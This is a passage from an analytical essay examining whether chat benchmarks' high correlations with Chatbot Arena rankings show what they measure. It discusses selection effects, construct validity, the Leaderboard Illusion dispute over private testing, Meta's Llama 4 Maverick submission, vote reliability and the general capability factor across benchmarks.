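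Searching through enough tests will also turn up high correlations with Arena scores in unlikely ones. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compares many tasks with the Arena scores of 13 models and finds the highest correlation, about 0.97, for HotpotQA-FullWiki, a test of answering questions from Wikipedia. That is as high as the correlations reported for most chat benchmarks, yet few people would use this test to decide which chatbot writes better letters.

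When only a few models are ranked, small changes in their order can look like progress. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which has models compete with one another before a committee of LLM judges, reports a rho of 0.917 on nine models, falling to 0.883 without the committee's discussions. Two swaps between neighbours in the ranking could produce that difference. *DR-Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents that research questions on the web, reports a rho of 0.94 with human votes on six models, the value that results when the two rankings differ by a single swap between neighbours. The Pearson correlation for the same six is 0.74. The paper reports both numbers, but if it had reported only one, readers' impressions would have depended heavily on which.

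Benchmark makers can prevent or at least expose this kind of selection. For example, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports its correlations with the Arena rankings both with and without style control, and finds a similar trend. *EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether LLMs can build efficient substitutes for existing benchmarks. It withholds some models' scores during construction and blocks all queries to those models, then checks whether the new benchmark ranks them correctly.

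*RehearsalBench* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a comparison. It tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes at a company, and compares the resulting ranking with one based on 33 real changes. It fixed its criteria for agreement before running the benchmark and marked the one check added later. Rho was 0.92 across 12 models and stayed at 0.90 or above whichever model was removed, but the bootstrap interval went down to 0.50. Removing one model at a time shows that no single model produces the result, but it doesn't correct for selection if the designers had already seen all of them. Fixing the criteria in advance protects better against that.

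In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing Arena-Hard itself on held-out models. They had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the results blind on a separate voting site. None of these chatbots existed when the makers of Arena-Hard and WildBench chose their prompts and judges. The rank correlation (rho) with the human ranking was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for the second version of Arena-Hard. With ten models, chance alone would give a rho above 0.65 or below -0.65 only about one time in twenty, so the selection of prompts and judges can't fully explain the agreement.

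The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Selection could explain a fall from 0.93 or 0.99 to 0.85, but so could a small sample, a ranking fitted to only 795 votes, or a revised benchmark. WildBench's figure may also be too high, for two reasons. It was the best result among the 20 benchmarks that Huang and colleagues ran, and even this outside test may have shared material with WildBench, because visitors could draw ready-made questions from a bank that came mostly from WildChat, the same logs from which WildBench takes its tasks.

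### Defining quality as a high Arena rank

Suppose a good answer just means one that Arena voters prefer. Then the argument's first premise, that the Arena ranking soundly measures how well models answer people, is true by definition, and no correlation can count for or against it. A rho of 1 would show that the benchmark reproduces the Arena ranking perfectly. If a defender then cited the benchmark's success as a sign that the Arena measures quality in some sense beyond voter preference, the argument would be strictly circular.

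Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain when this kind of definition is harmless. Concurrent validity suits a tester who wants to replace one test with another, for instance a dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test. Similarly, an employer may use a test with wooden blocks to predict job performance without caring about skill with blocks. In such studies the tester cares about the criterion itself. These studies require, in a phrase Cronbach and Meehl take from the psychologist Bechtoldt, "acceptance of a set of operations as an adequate definition" of the thing measured. If the tester wants to measure something beyond the criterion, a correlation with the criterion isn't enough.

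They illustrate this with a test meant to detect compulsive rigidity by whether patients count the dots in a drawing. Researchers might validate it against a psychiatrist's ratings. But the psychiatrist may have called a patient rigid because he straightened a crooked desk blotter, which is no better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. If the test and the ratings agree, we should conclude that both reflect some common factor, and labelling one of them "the criterion" doesn't make it more trustworthy. Likewise, when an LLM judge agrees with Arena voters, the common factor may be an ability to recognize good answers or a bias toward long ones.

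Benchmark papers seldom state the definition, but some infer quality from votes without further evidence. *Auto-Arena* treats Arena scores as a trustworthy indicator of both human preferences and "general capabilities". *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports correlations (rho) of up to 0.70 between the Arena and a benchmark built to resist cheating, then concludes that the benchmark's tests "effectively capture the realistic capabilities of LLMs". That conclusion follows only if the Arena ranking already captures those capabilities. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) takes Arena votes as ground truth because Arena-Hard's makers did so. Repeated use of this convention makes results easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that the convention is right.

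Taken too far, the charge would also rule out all validation, because every criterion would need to be validated against a better one. Cronbach and Meehl call this regress "infinite frustration". They point out that a test can begin with a poor criterion and become better than it. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury thermometers had to agree roughly with touch before anyone would take them seriously. Thermometers then proved better, because different observers got the same reading, melting points came out nearly constant, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. A defender can say that chat benchmarks are at the start of the same process, with the Arena in the role of touch.

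That is a fair defence of starting with the Arena. But people came to trust thermometers because later evidence showed which to believe when thermometers and touch disagreed, not because the two agreed. A correlation with the Arena ranking can't provide such evidence about a benchmark, because every disagreement counts as the benchmark's mistake.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies Cronbach and Meehl's account to language models. In his version, concurrent validity means that two benchmarks for the same task correlate strongly, provided that they were built independently and each contains a representative sample of the task. He treats whether a score predicts performance in real use, such as filling in tax forms, as a separate question.

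Arena-Hard and the Arena are not very independent, for the reasons given above. The Arena and *LiveBench* are much more independent, but it is less clear that they test the same task, since Arena voters choose the answer they like and *LiveBench* marks answers right or wrong. The more a second test differs from the Arena, the more impressive a correlation between them is, but the harder it is to say what both measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sets out standards for psychological research with language models, adds that "correlations with external criteria mean little when the construct itself is incoherent". If "answering people well" mixes accuracy, tone and thoroughness in unspecified proportions, finding more tests that correlate with the Arena won't settle what it means.

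### When the claim is only about votes

A developer who only wants to forecast Arena scores doesn't need the first premise, so their reasoning isn't strictly circular. Shared material then helps, because a forecaster should use prompts like the ones voters will send. It would mislead only someone who applied the forecast to other users, whose requests may be quite different.

Even in this modest use, selection can exaggerate how accurate the forecasts will be, though it doesn't make the argument circular. The benchmark's makers never saw the developer's new model, so the 0.85 that Huang and colleagues found on new models is probably a better guide to how far the developer can trust Arena-Hard than the 0.986 in the abstract, at least if nobody has trained the new model to score well with the judge or built the judge into it.

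## The objection that the Arena ranking is the wrong standard

Most people who quote a benchmark score want it to show how well models answer people's requests, not just predict votes, so they need the Arena ranking to measure this well. Critics object that the ranking partly reflects things unrelated to good answers and ignores much of what makes an answer good.

### Contamination and deficiency

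Psychologists who study hiring have names for both faults. Suppose a company validates a hiring test for salespeople by comparing their scores with their first-year sales. Sales depend partly on whether someone got a rich or a poor district, so they are a contaminated criterion, one that includes something it shouldn't. They are also a deficient criterion, one that leaves out something it should include, because they don't measure whether customers were happy with what they bought.

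Arena votes can be contaminated for mundane reasons. In September 2025, Arena noticed that a popular new image generator had brought in visitors who asked for pictures in comparisons where the models could only reply in text. Votes on those replies were poor evidence of how well the models handle text, and Arena filtered them out of its vision and text rankings.

Arena voters' preference for long or heavily formatted answers is harder to deal with, because a benchmark's judge can share it. Suppose a quarter of the variation in models' Arena scores comes from style and the rest from answer quality, and that style and quality are unrelated. A benchmark that measured quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.87 with the Arena (the square root of 0.75). A benchmark whose judge favored the same style to the same degree could get close to 1, so anyone choosing by correlation would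 pick the worse benchmark.

Critics call the ranking deficient because voters see too little of a model's work. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rankings based on votes show how convincing ordinary users find a model's answers to everyday questions, not how well the model handles long tasks with serious consequences. Most Arena visitors vote after a single reply, before acting on it. Someone who asks how to report foreign income can tell at once whether the explanation is clear, but may not find out for a year whether it was correct.

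The site's design also limits what people ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. In a released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena has since reduced some of these gaps by counting votes from longer chats and adding a separate ranking for agents. But makers of chat benchmarks mostly compare their results with the text ranking. A benchmark made of short, single-turn prompts has much the same gaps as that ranking, so readers can't detect those gaps from a high correlation between the two.

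### Private testing and access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is mainly about how Arena runs the site. Singh and colleagues analysed the record of leaderboard changes and about 2 million comparisons, which the site calls battles. They covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles came from data Arena had released. The team also had about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to models made by Cohere, an AI company, and 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves in early 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models too rarely.

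"The Leaderboard Illusion" found unnamed models that companies were testing before release in the Arena battles collected for the paper. It counted 27 from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 with the Arena's separate ranking for image understanding included. A company can test many versions of a model this way and release the one that scores highest, and the public never learns how the others did.

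LMArena, as the organisation then called itself, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table sets the main criticisms beside its replies. (Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. Fully open-source models are more open still, and proprietary models are available only through their makers' services.)

| Subject | Criticism | Reply |
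|---|---|---|
| Who can test privately | A few favoured companies, under an unstated policy | Any developer, under a policy public since March 2024; Cohere itself tested 9 models in early 2025 |
| Gain from testing many variants | About 50 points for 20 variants, in a simulation | About 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, fading as new votes arrive |
| Identical copies of one model | Scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between | The confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is noise |
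| Shares of the data | OpenAI 20.4%, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7% | Open models 40.9% |
| How often models appear | One model in up to 34% of a day's battles for Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% for the startup Reka | The best models appear more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience |
| Retired models | 205 of 243 models all but removed, only 47 of them officially listed | A promise to mark retired models clearly |

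The two sides are closer on data shares than they seem. LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama. But Singh and colleagues count those models separately, at 29.7%, and fully open-source models at 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's own 40.9%. LMArena's figure also does not answer the main complaint, that two companies together received about 40% of the data.

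Unequal shares of the Arena's prompts matter because a company with more prompts can tailor its models more closely to what visitors ask. They don't bias the ranking directly, because the fit gives less weight to votes on frequent pairings. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers had to rely on public releases or request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of having more prompts by training models on Arena data.

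The argument about private testing is harder to settle, because testing many versions can raise a company's score in two ways. One is luck, since a company could submit 50 identical copies of a model and publish the highest score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many variants, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose.

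A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck can raise a model's score. On the Elo scale used in chess, a model that wins half its comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical copies will score, on average, about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. A 14-point lead means winning 52% of comparisons instead of 50%, and new votes after release shrink that lead.

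The other way is to pick a version that voters really do prefer. Arena sees nothing wrong with this, since "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a good reply if voters can identify the best model, but the critics dispute that they can. Suppose two companies each have twenty finished versions of a model, all equally accurate but some chattier than others. One company tests its versions on the Arena and releases the one voters like best, which is the chattiest. The other chooses by its own tests. The first company will rank higher although its answers are no better, and it will keep its lead as more votes come in.

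Cohere ran a small trial on the Arena with two versions of its model Aya-Vision-32B, which its internal tests had rated about equally. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, so some or all of the gap could be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues also worry about scores that go out of date. They simulated four models on two kinds of task, with model B beating model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. When they retired D before the second kind became common, the ranking changed, because D's old results no longer represented the tasks people were setting. The win rates are invented, so the simulation can't show how large the effect is on the real leaderboard. But the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English did rise, from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A benchmark maker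 who compares old and new models in one list may therefore be relying on votes about rather different requests. Singh and colleagues present retirement as a disadvantage for open models in particular, but the gap is modest, as the site had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *llama 4*, said that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on the Arena. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Maverick quickly took second place. But the version that people could download was different from the experimental one ranked on the Arena.

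LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles for public review and complained that Meta should have made clear that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025), the model in these battles wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version of Maverick, it came 32nd, below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. That rank comes from a user's post of 11 April, which Tech Edition reproduced in *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

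Meta had a partial defence. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of the one it submitted. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, also denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks.

If the Arena ranking only has to record what voters like, it was accurate here. Visitors preferred the experimental version, and the mistake was to credit the downloadable model with that version's score. That mistake would still mislead someone who validated a benchmark by running it on the downloadable Maverick and comparing the result with the published Arena score, because an accurate benchmark would appear to misplace the model by thirty places.

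The case also suggests how far tuning a model for voters can raise its ranking. It doesn't show how much of the gap was due to style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways. Style control would have removed some of the advantage, but its original form doesn't adjust for emoticons or a friendly tone.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having an unstated policy on private testing, but promised to say explicitly in a future version of its policy that any developer could test several variants. It did so in its September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025). Under that policy, LMArena also marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrived.

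By April 2026, Arena was publishing a list of retired models. It also described the chance of a public model appearing in a battle as "typically uniform", with exceptions such as new and leading models, whereas in 2025 the chance had risen with a model's score. To address the problem that Maverick exposed, companies that offer a model on Arena shortly before its full release must now confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

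Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to set a public limit on private testing, perhaps three variants at a time, and to publish every variant's score permanently. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test multiple variants, with no stated maximum, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison makes a milder request, for a footnote on the top model giving the number of variants its developer tested and their scores. That would let readers judge how much selection contributed to a high rank.

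Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive. This makes disclosure more important, though it isn't evidence that Arena has favoured any customer.

### How much a vote is worth

Even with perfect rules, the ranking could only be as good as the votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of 55,000 released Arena votes on 64 models with random votes. Of the three models they tracked, one rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st.

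Nobody knows how many Arena voters are careless, but random votes average out when there are enough of them, as an LLM judge's random errors do. Dishonest votes are more dangerous because they all push the ranking in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, and each rose by at least four places when 10% of the votes were dishonest votes in its favor. Together, though, the three models appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so their ranks were already unstable.

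Careful people can also disagree. The same team asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and judged five aspects of each answer, including its reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 on Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The MT-Bench raters agreed 63% of the time including ties, which is roughly 0.45 on a similar scale if they would agree 33% of the time by chance. Four students are a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests that the value of a vote depends heavily on the question. Zhao and colleagues still see some value in such votes, since frequent disagreement may show that two models are about equally good.

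Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes with the most influence on a ranking, removed them and fitted the scores again. On the Arena, removing two votes chosen this way, 0.003% of those examined, changed which model ranked first. Removing two votes at random would almost never have any effect. The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so a benchmark should not be expected to reproduce their order.

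Rankings from MT-Bench's human votes were harder to overturn. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is probably because the raters were experts and the prompts were carefully written. They found no consistent difference in fragility between rankings from human votes and rankings from LLM judges, so replacing voters with a judge doesn't make close contests any more stable.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether the preferences people record are preferences at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on such judgments.) In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several political issues. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Other research has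 found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so a change in wording or order can reverse it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in two collections of ratings used in AI research. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings changed by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

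They didn't examine Arena votes, and they concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Arena voters can also declare a tie, so they don't have to invent a preference. But it is hard to check whether a given vote reflects a stable attitude, because the usual method is to ask the same person again later, and an Arena visitor normally writes a prompt, votes once and moves on.

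The argument against using Arena votes as a standard is strongest when voters without a real preference all rely on the same cue, such as which answer looks more thorough, because an LLM judge can rely on that cue too. If these voters clicked at random instead, their votes would cancel out and no judge could predict them.

### Why makers still use the Arena

Defenders can accept much of this criticism and still prefer the Arena to the alternatives, because its prompts are mostly new and come from people who want an answer. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including close paraphrases. They present this as an opportunity for companies to prepare for next month's prompts. But more than nine in ten prompts did not recur, whereas a fixed benchmark reuses all of its prompts every time.

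Defenders can also point out that Arena has fixed several faults after learning of them. The style control that LMSYS introduced in 2024 reduces the best-known source of contamination, though only for the features it includes. Among Arena's critics, Zhao and colleagues call open voting platforms an "invaluable resource" for researchers, and Singh and colleagues want to reform Arena rather than close it.

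No other human ranking covers as many models and kinds of request as the Arena. Willison relays the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion to look at OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models and publishes how much they use each one. Its customers have chosen models for real work, often with their own money. But a model can be popular there because it is cheap, so price would distort usage as a measure of answer quality, just as style distorts the Arena ranking. Willison notes that one very large customer could also shift OpenRouter's ranking by changing models.

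The best reply to the charge of contamination may come from *MixEval* and *LiveBench*, which use no judges or voters who could be swayed by style. If style and quality are unrelated, as in the earlier example, and these tests measure quality alone, their correlations of 0.93 and 0.91 with the Arena mean that style could account for at most about 14% to 17% of the variation in Arena scores (one minus the square of each correlation). The assumption that style and quality are unrelated is weak, however, because a company with the money and skill to make a model accurate can also make it pleasant to read. A test of accuracy would then agree with the votes even if most voters were responding to style.

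## Does the agreement show what the benchmark measures?

If money and skill make a company's model both more accurate and more pleasant to read, they may well improve most of its other abilities too. A test of almost any ability could then rank models much as the Arena does. If a school tested pupils aged six to sixteen on spelling and running speed, the two rankings would agree closely because older children do better at both, but the race would not measure spelling. Comparisons with the Arena often include both old, small models and new, large ones, so a high correlation may show only that a chat benchmark can tell strong models from weak ones.

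### Tests of other skills

The evidence most awkward for chat benchmarks comes from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words or using a keyword three times. The program doesn't check whether the answer is otherwise helpful or true. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan compared 23 models' scores on IFEval and several other benchmarks with the Arena's style-controlled ranking of 18 April 2025, then repeated the comparison using the ranking without style control.

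| Benchmark | What decides the score | Rho, Arena with style control | Rho, Arena without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose version | Fixed rules | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| AlignEval, Claude version | The model's choices between other answers | 0.885 | 0.848 |
| MixEval-Hard | Known answers | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | LLM judge | 0.746 | 0.815 |

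(The loose version of IFEval forgives small departures, such as an introductory line before the answer.)

With 23 models, IFEval's lead over Arena-Hard in the first column is too small to matter. But if the correlation were evidence that Arena-Hard measures how well models answer people, it would be equally good evidence that IFEval does.

AlignEval, which Liu, Liu and Cohan introduce in the same paper, scores models on how they judge answers rather than on the answers they write. It shows a model 2,671 prompts, each with two ready-made answers, and checks how well the model's choices match those of a stronger LLM, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Judging answers and writing them are different skills, but models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. In a trial with 15 models and Arena-Hard's prompts, the ranking by judging and the ranking by writing had a rho of 0.97. GPT-4o's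 verdicts determined both rankings. That figure excludes the half of the comparisons in which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, rho was 0.79.

Combining tests raised the agreement further. When Liu, Liu and Cohan averaged each model's ranks on AlignEval and IFEval, the averaged ranks had a rho of 0.946 with the style-controlled Arena ranking, the same as for Arena-Hard and IFEval together. So two tests that don't measure whether a model's answers are helpful can agree with the Arena ranking as closely as a combination that includes a leading chat benchmark.

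The paper adds that every chat benchmark correlated less with the Arena than its makers had reported at release, probably because the 23 models were stronger. The drop is clear for AlpacaEval and MixEval, whose makers had claimed correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 (for MixEval-Hard). Here the correlations were 0.815 and 0.727, even without style control. Arena-Hard held up better. Without style control on either side, its rho was 0.936, almost the same as the 0.932 reported for the English ranking in 2024. With style control on both sides, it was 0.882, well below the 0.986 in Arena-Hard's abstract, although that figure used only votes on hard English prompts.

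The table also shows that style control brought the Arena ranking closer to the three tests that have no LLM judge and moved it away from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. This would be expected if the judges share some of the voters' taste for style. However, the correlation for the strict version of IFEval fell slightly, from 0.895 to 0.880.

Defenders can answer that some tests don't track the Arena closely. *Auto-Arena* reports a rho of only 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The Open LLM Leaderboard, an average of six exam-style benchmarks, had a rho of −0.15. The chat benchmarks correlated much more strongly, with 0.86 for Arena-Hard, 0.83 for MT-Bench and 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. If almost any test correlated strongly with the Arena, MMLU and GPQA should have had higher correlations.

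These figures may not be comparable. According to the table's caption, they cover nine models, but with nine untied ranks rho can only be a multiple of 1/60, and none of the rival benchmarks' figures is such a multiple. *Auto-Arena* probably used a different set of models for each figure, in which case the gap between GPQA and Arena-Hard may partly reflect which models were in each set.

Larger comparisons also give different results. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) correlated existing benchmarks with the Arena in samples of up to 15, 30 and 66 models.

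| Benchmark | What it tests | Rho with the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chat, with an LLM judge | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| WildBench | Chat, with an LLM judge | 0.89 to 0.91 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions correctly | 0.80 to 0.81 |

Here too the sets of models differ, because each figure covers only the models with scores on both the benchmark and the Arena. But an exam and a test of emotional intelligence correlated with the Arena about as strongly as WildBench did, and far more strongly than MMLU and GPQA did in *Auto-Arena*. Most broad tests seem to track the Arena, provided the models differ enough in overall strength. Narrower tests do so less reliably, since Ni and colleagues found that only one of eight single-subject benchmarks correlated with the Arena above 0.5.

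### A general factor

Benchmark rankings also correlate with one another, even when the benchmarks test different skills. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between those in different categories. (One passage on Epoch's page reverses these figures, but the rest of the page supports this order.) A mathematics test therefore predicts how models rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts how they rank on another mathematics test.

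Psychologists noticed the same pattern in pupils more than a century ago. Those who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists developed factor analysis to study this. The method uses a table of correlations between tests to identify a small number of underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. If one factor explains most of the correlation, the tests largely rank people by a single general ability.

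Language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The data cover 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, and twelve benchmarks ranging from academic knowledge to simulated paid work. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 and no pair correlated negatively. Under a standard statistical rule, the data supported only one underlying factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results aren't independent.

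Benchmarks don't always correlate strongly with each other. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations between six major benchmarks were positive, but HumanEval, a coding test, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro. This is weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure separate skills, because some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

Zhu also found signs that a single factor doesn't fully explain the scores. He held out each of the four benchmarks of paid or practical work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and a summary with three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance, although it disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Benchmarks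 can agree strongly overall and still contain some information that a single index misses. A chat benchmark may contain such information about how well models answer people, but its overall correlation with the Arena can't show whether it does.

### Telling one concept from another

Under Freiesleben's strict version of discriminant validity for language models, reasoning scores should not correlate with scores for theoretically distinct abilities, such as social intelligence. Very few benchmarks could meet this standard. Yin and colleagues have models judge one another's answers in nine areas, including algebra, biology and social reasoning. The ranking in every area correlated above 0.85 with both the Arena's overall ranking and its mathematics ranking. On this evidence, a model's skill at social reasoning is a good guide to how voters will rate it at mathematics.

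Part of that agreement may come from the method, because the same models judge all nine areas. Campbell and Fiske's design separates the effect of the concept from the effect of the method by comparing tests that share a concept with tests that share a method. Their standard is also more lenient than Freiesleben's. Tests of the same concept should correlate more strongly than tests of different concepts, but tests of different concepts can still correlate.

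In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this design to AI benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labeled each benchmark by what its makers meant it to measure. Four labels covered capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven covered safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then compared the model rankings on the remaining 48.

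Most capability benchmarks failed even the lenient standard. A reasoning benchmark often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as well as it agreed with other reasoning benchmarks, and only summarization benchmarks agreed clearly more with each other than with other kinds. Among safety benchmarks, two for bias or two for refusal often agreed weakly or even ranked the models in opposite orders. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" may cover several things.

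When Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those with an LLM judge and all others, a shared scoring method strongly predicted whether two benchmarks would agree, while a shared concept no longer did. When they separated multiple choice, exact matching and LLM judges, both predicted agreement, but method had about twice the effect (regression coefficients of 0.275 for method and 0.138 for concept). Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench all use LLM judges, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they measure the same quality in answers. Their agreement with the Arena's human votes is better evidence, except where judges and voters share a bias.

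BBQ, a test of social bias, illustrates how a benchmark can measure something other than what its label suggests. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may just be reasoning badly. In the data, accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). *Safetywashing* (2024) had similarly found that about half of the safety tests it examined mostly tracked general capability, and that alignment tests were among those that tracked it most closely.

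Some benchmarks measure something other than a model's general strength. Over-refusal tests, for example, penalise a model for turning down harmless requests, a fault that refusal tests miss. In the data from Desai and colleagues, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, agreed far more with other over-refusal tests than with any capability tested. Chat benchmark makers who report only a correlation with the Arena haven't shown that their benchmark is more than another measure of general strength.

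### Holding capability fixed

Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general capability, which could explain why so many concepts look alike. In the school example, the remedy is to compare only children of the same age. Partial correlation similarly estimates how closely two measures would agree among models that were equal on a third.

Call the benchmark B, the Arena A and general capability C, and write r(BA) for the correlation between benchmark and Arena, and so on. The partial correlation is

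[r(BA) − r(BC) × r(AC)] / √[(1 − r(BC)²) × (1 − r(AC)²)].

The product in the numerator is the correlation B and A would have if capability were all they shared. The denominator rescales the difference to account for the variation in each that capability doesn't explain. If all three correlations are 0.90, the result is (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about 0.47. The benchmark then explains 81% of the variation in Arena scores (the square of 0.90), but only 22% of the variation that remains once capability is held fixed.

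The answer depends heavily on how closely the benchmark and the Arena each follow capability. In the next table, their correlation with each other is fixed at 0.90.

| Correlation of each with capability | Partial correlation between benchmark and Arena |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.95 | −0.03 |

A benchmark could correlate at 0.90 with human preference rankings whether it measures much of what voters want beyond general capability or only general capability. Readers can't tell which is true unless the benchmark's makers also report how it correlates with tests of other abilities.

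Two researchers have adjusted real data in this way, though not for chat benchmarks and the Arena. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. He predicted each model's score on each task from its number of parameters, then correlated the differences between predicted and actual scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size explained some of the agreement but far from all of it.

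Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size, which most developers of leading models no longer publish. The largest of three factors then accounted for 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, but with only 96 configurations that fall could be due to chance. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, so benchmark makers can raise their correlation with the Arena just by including a few old models.

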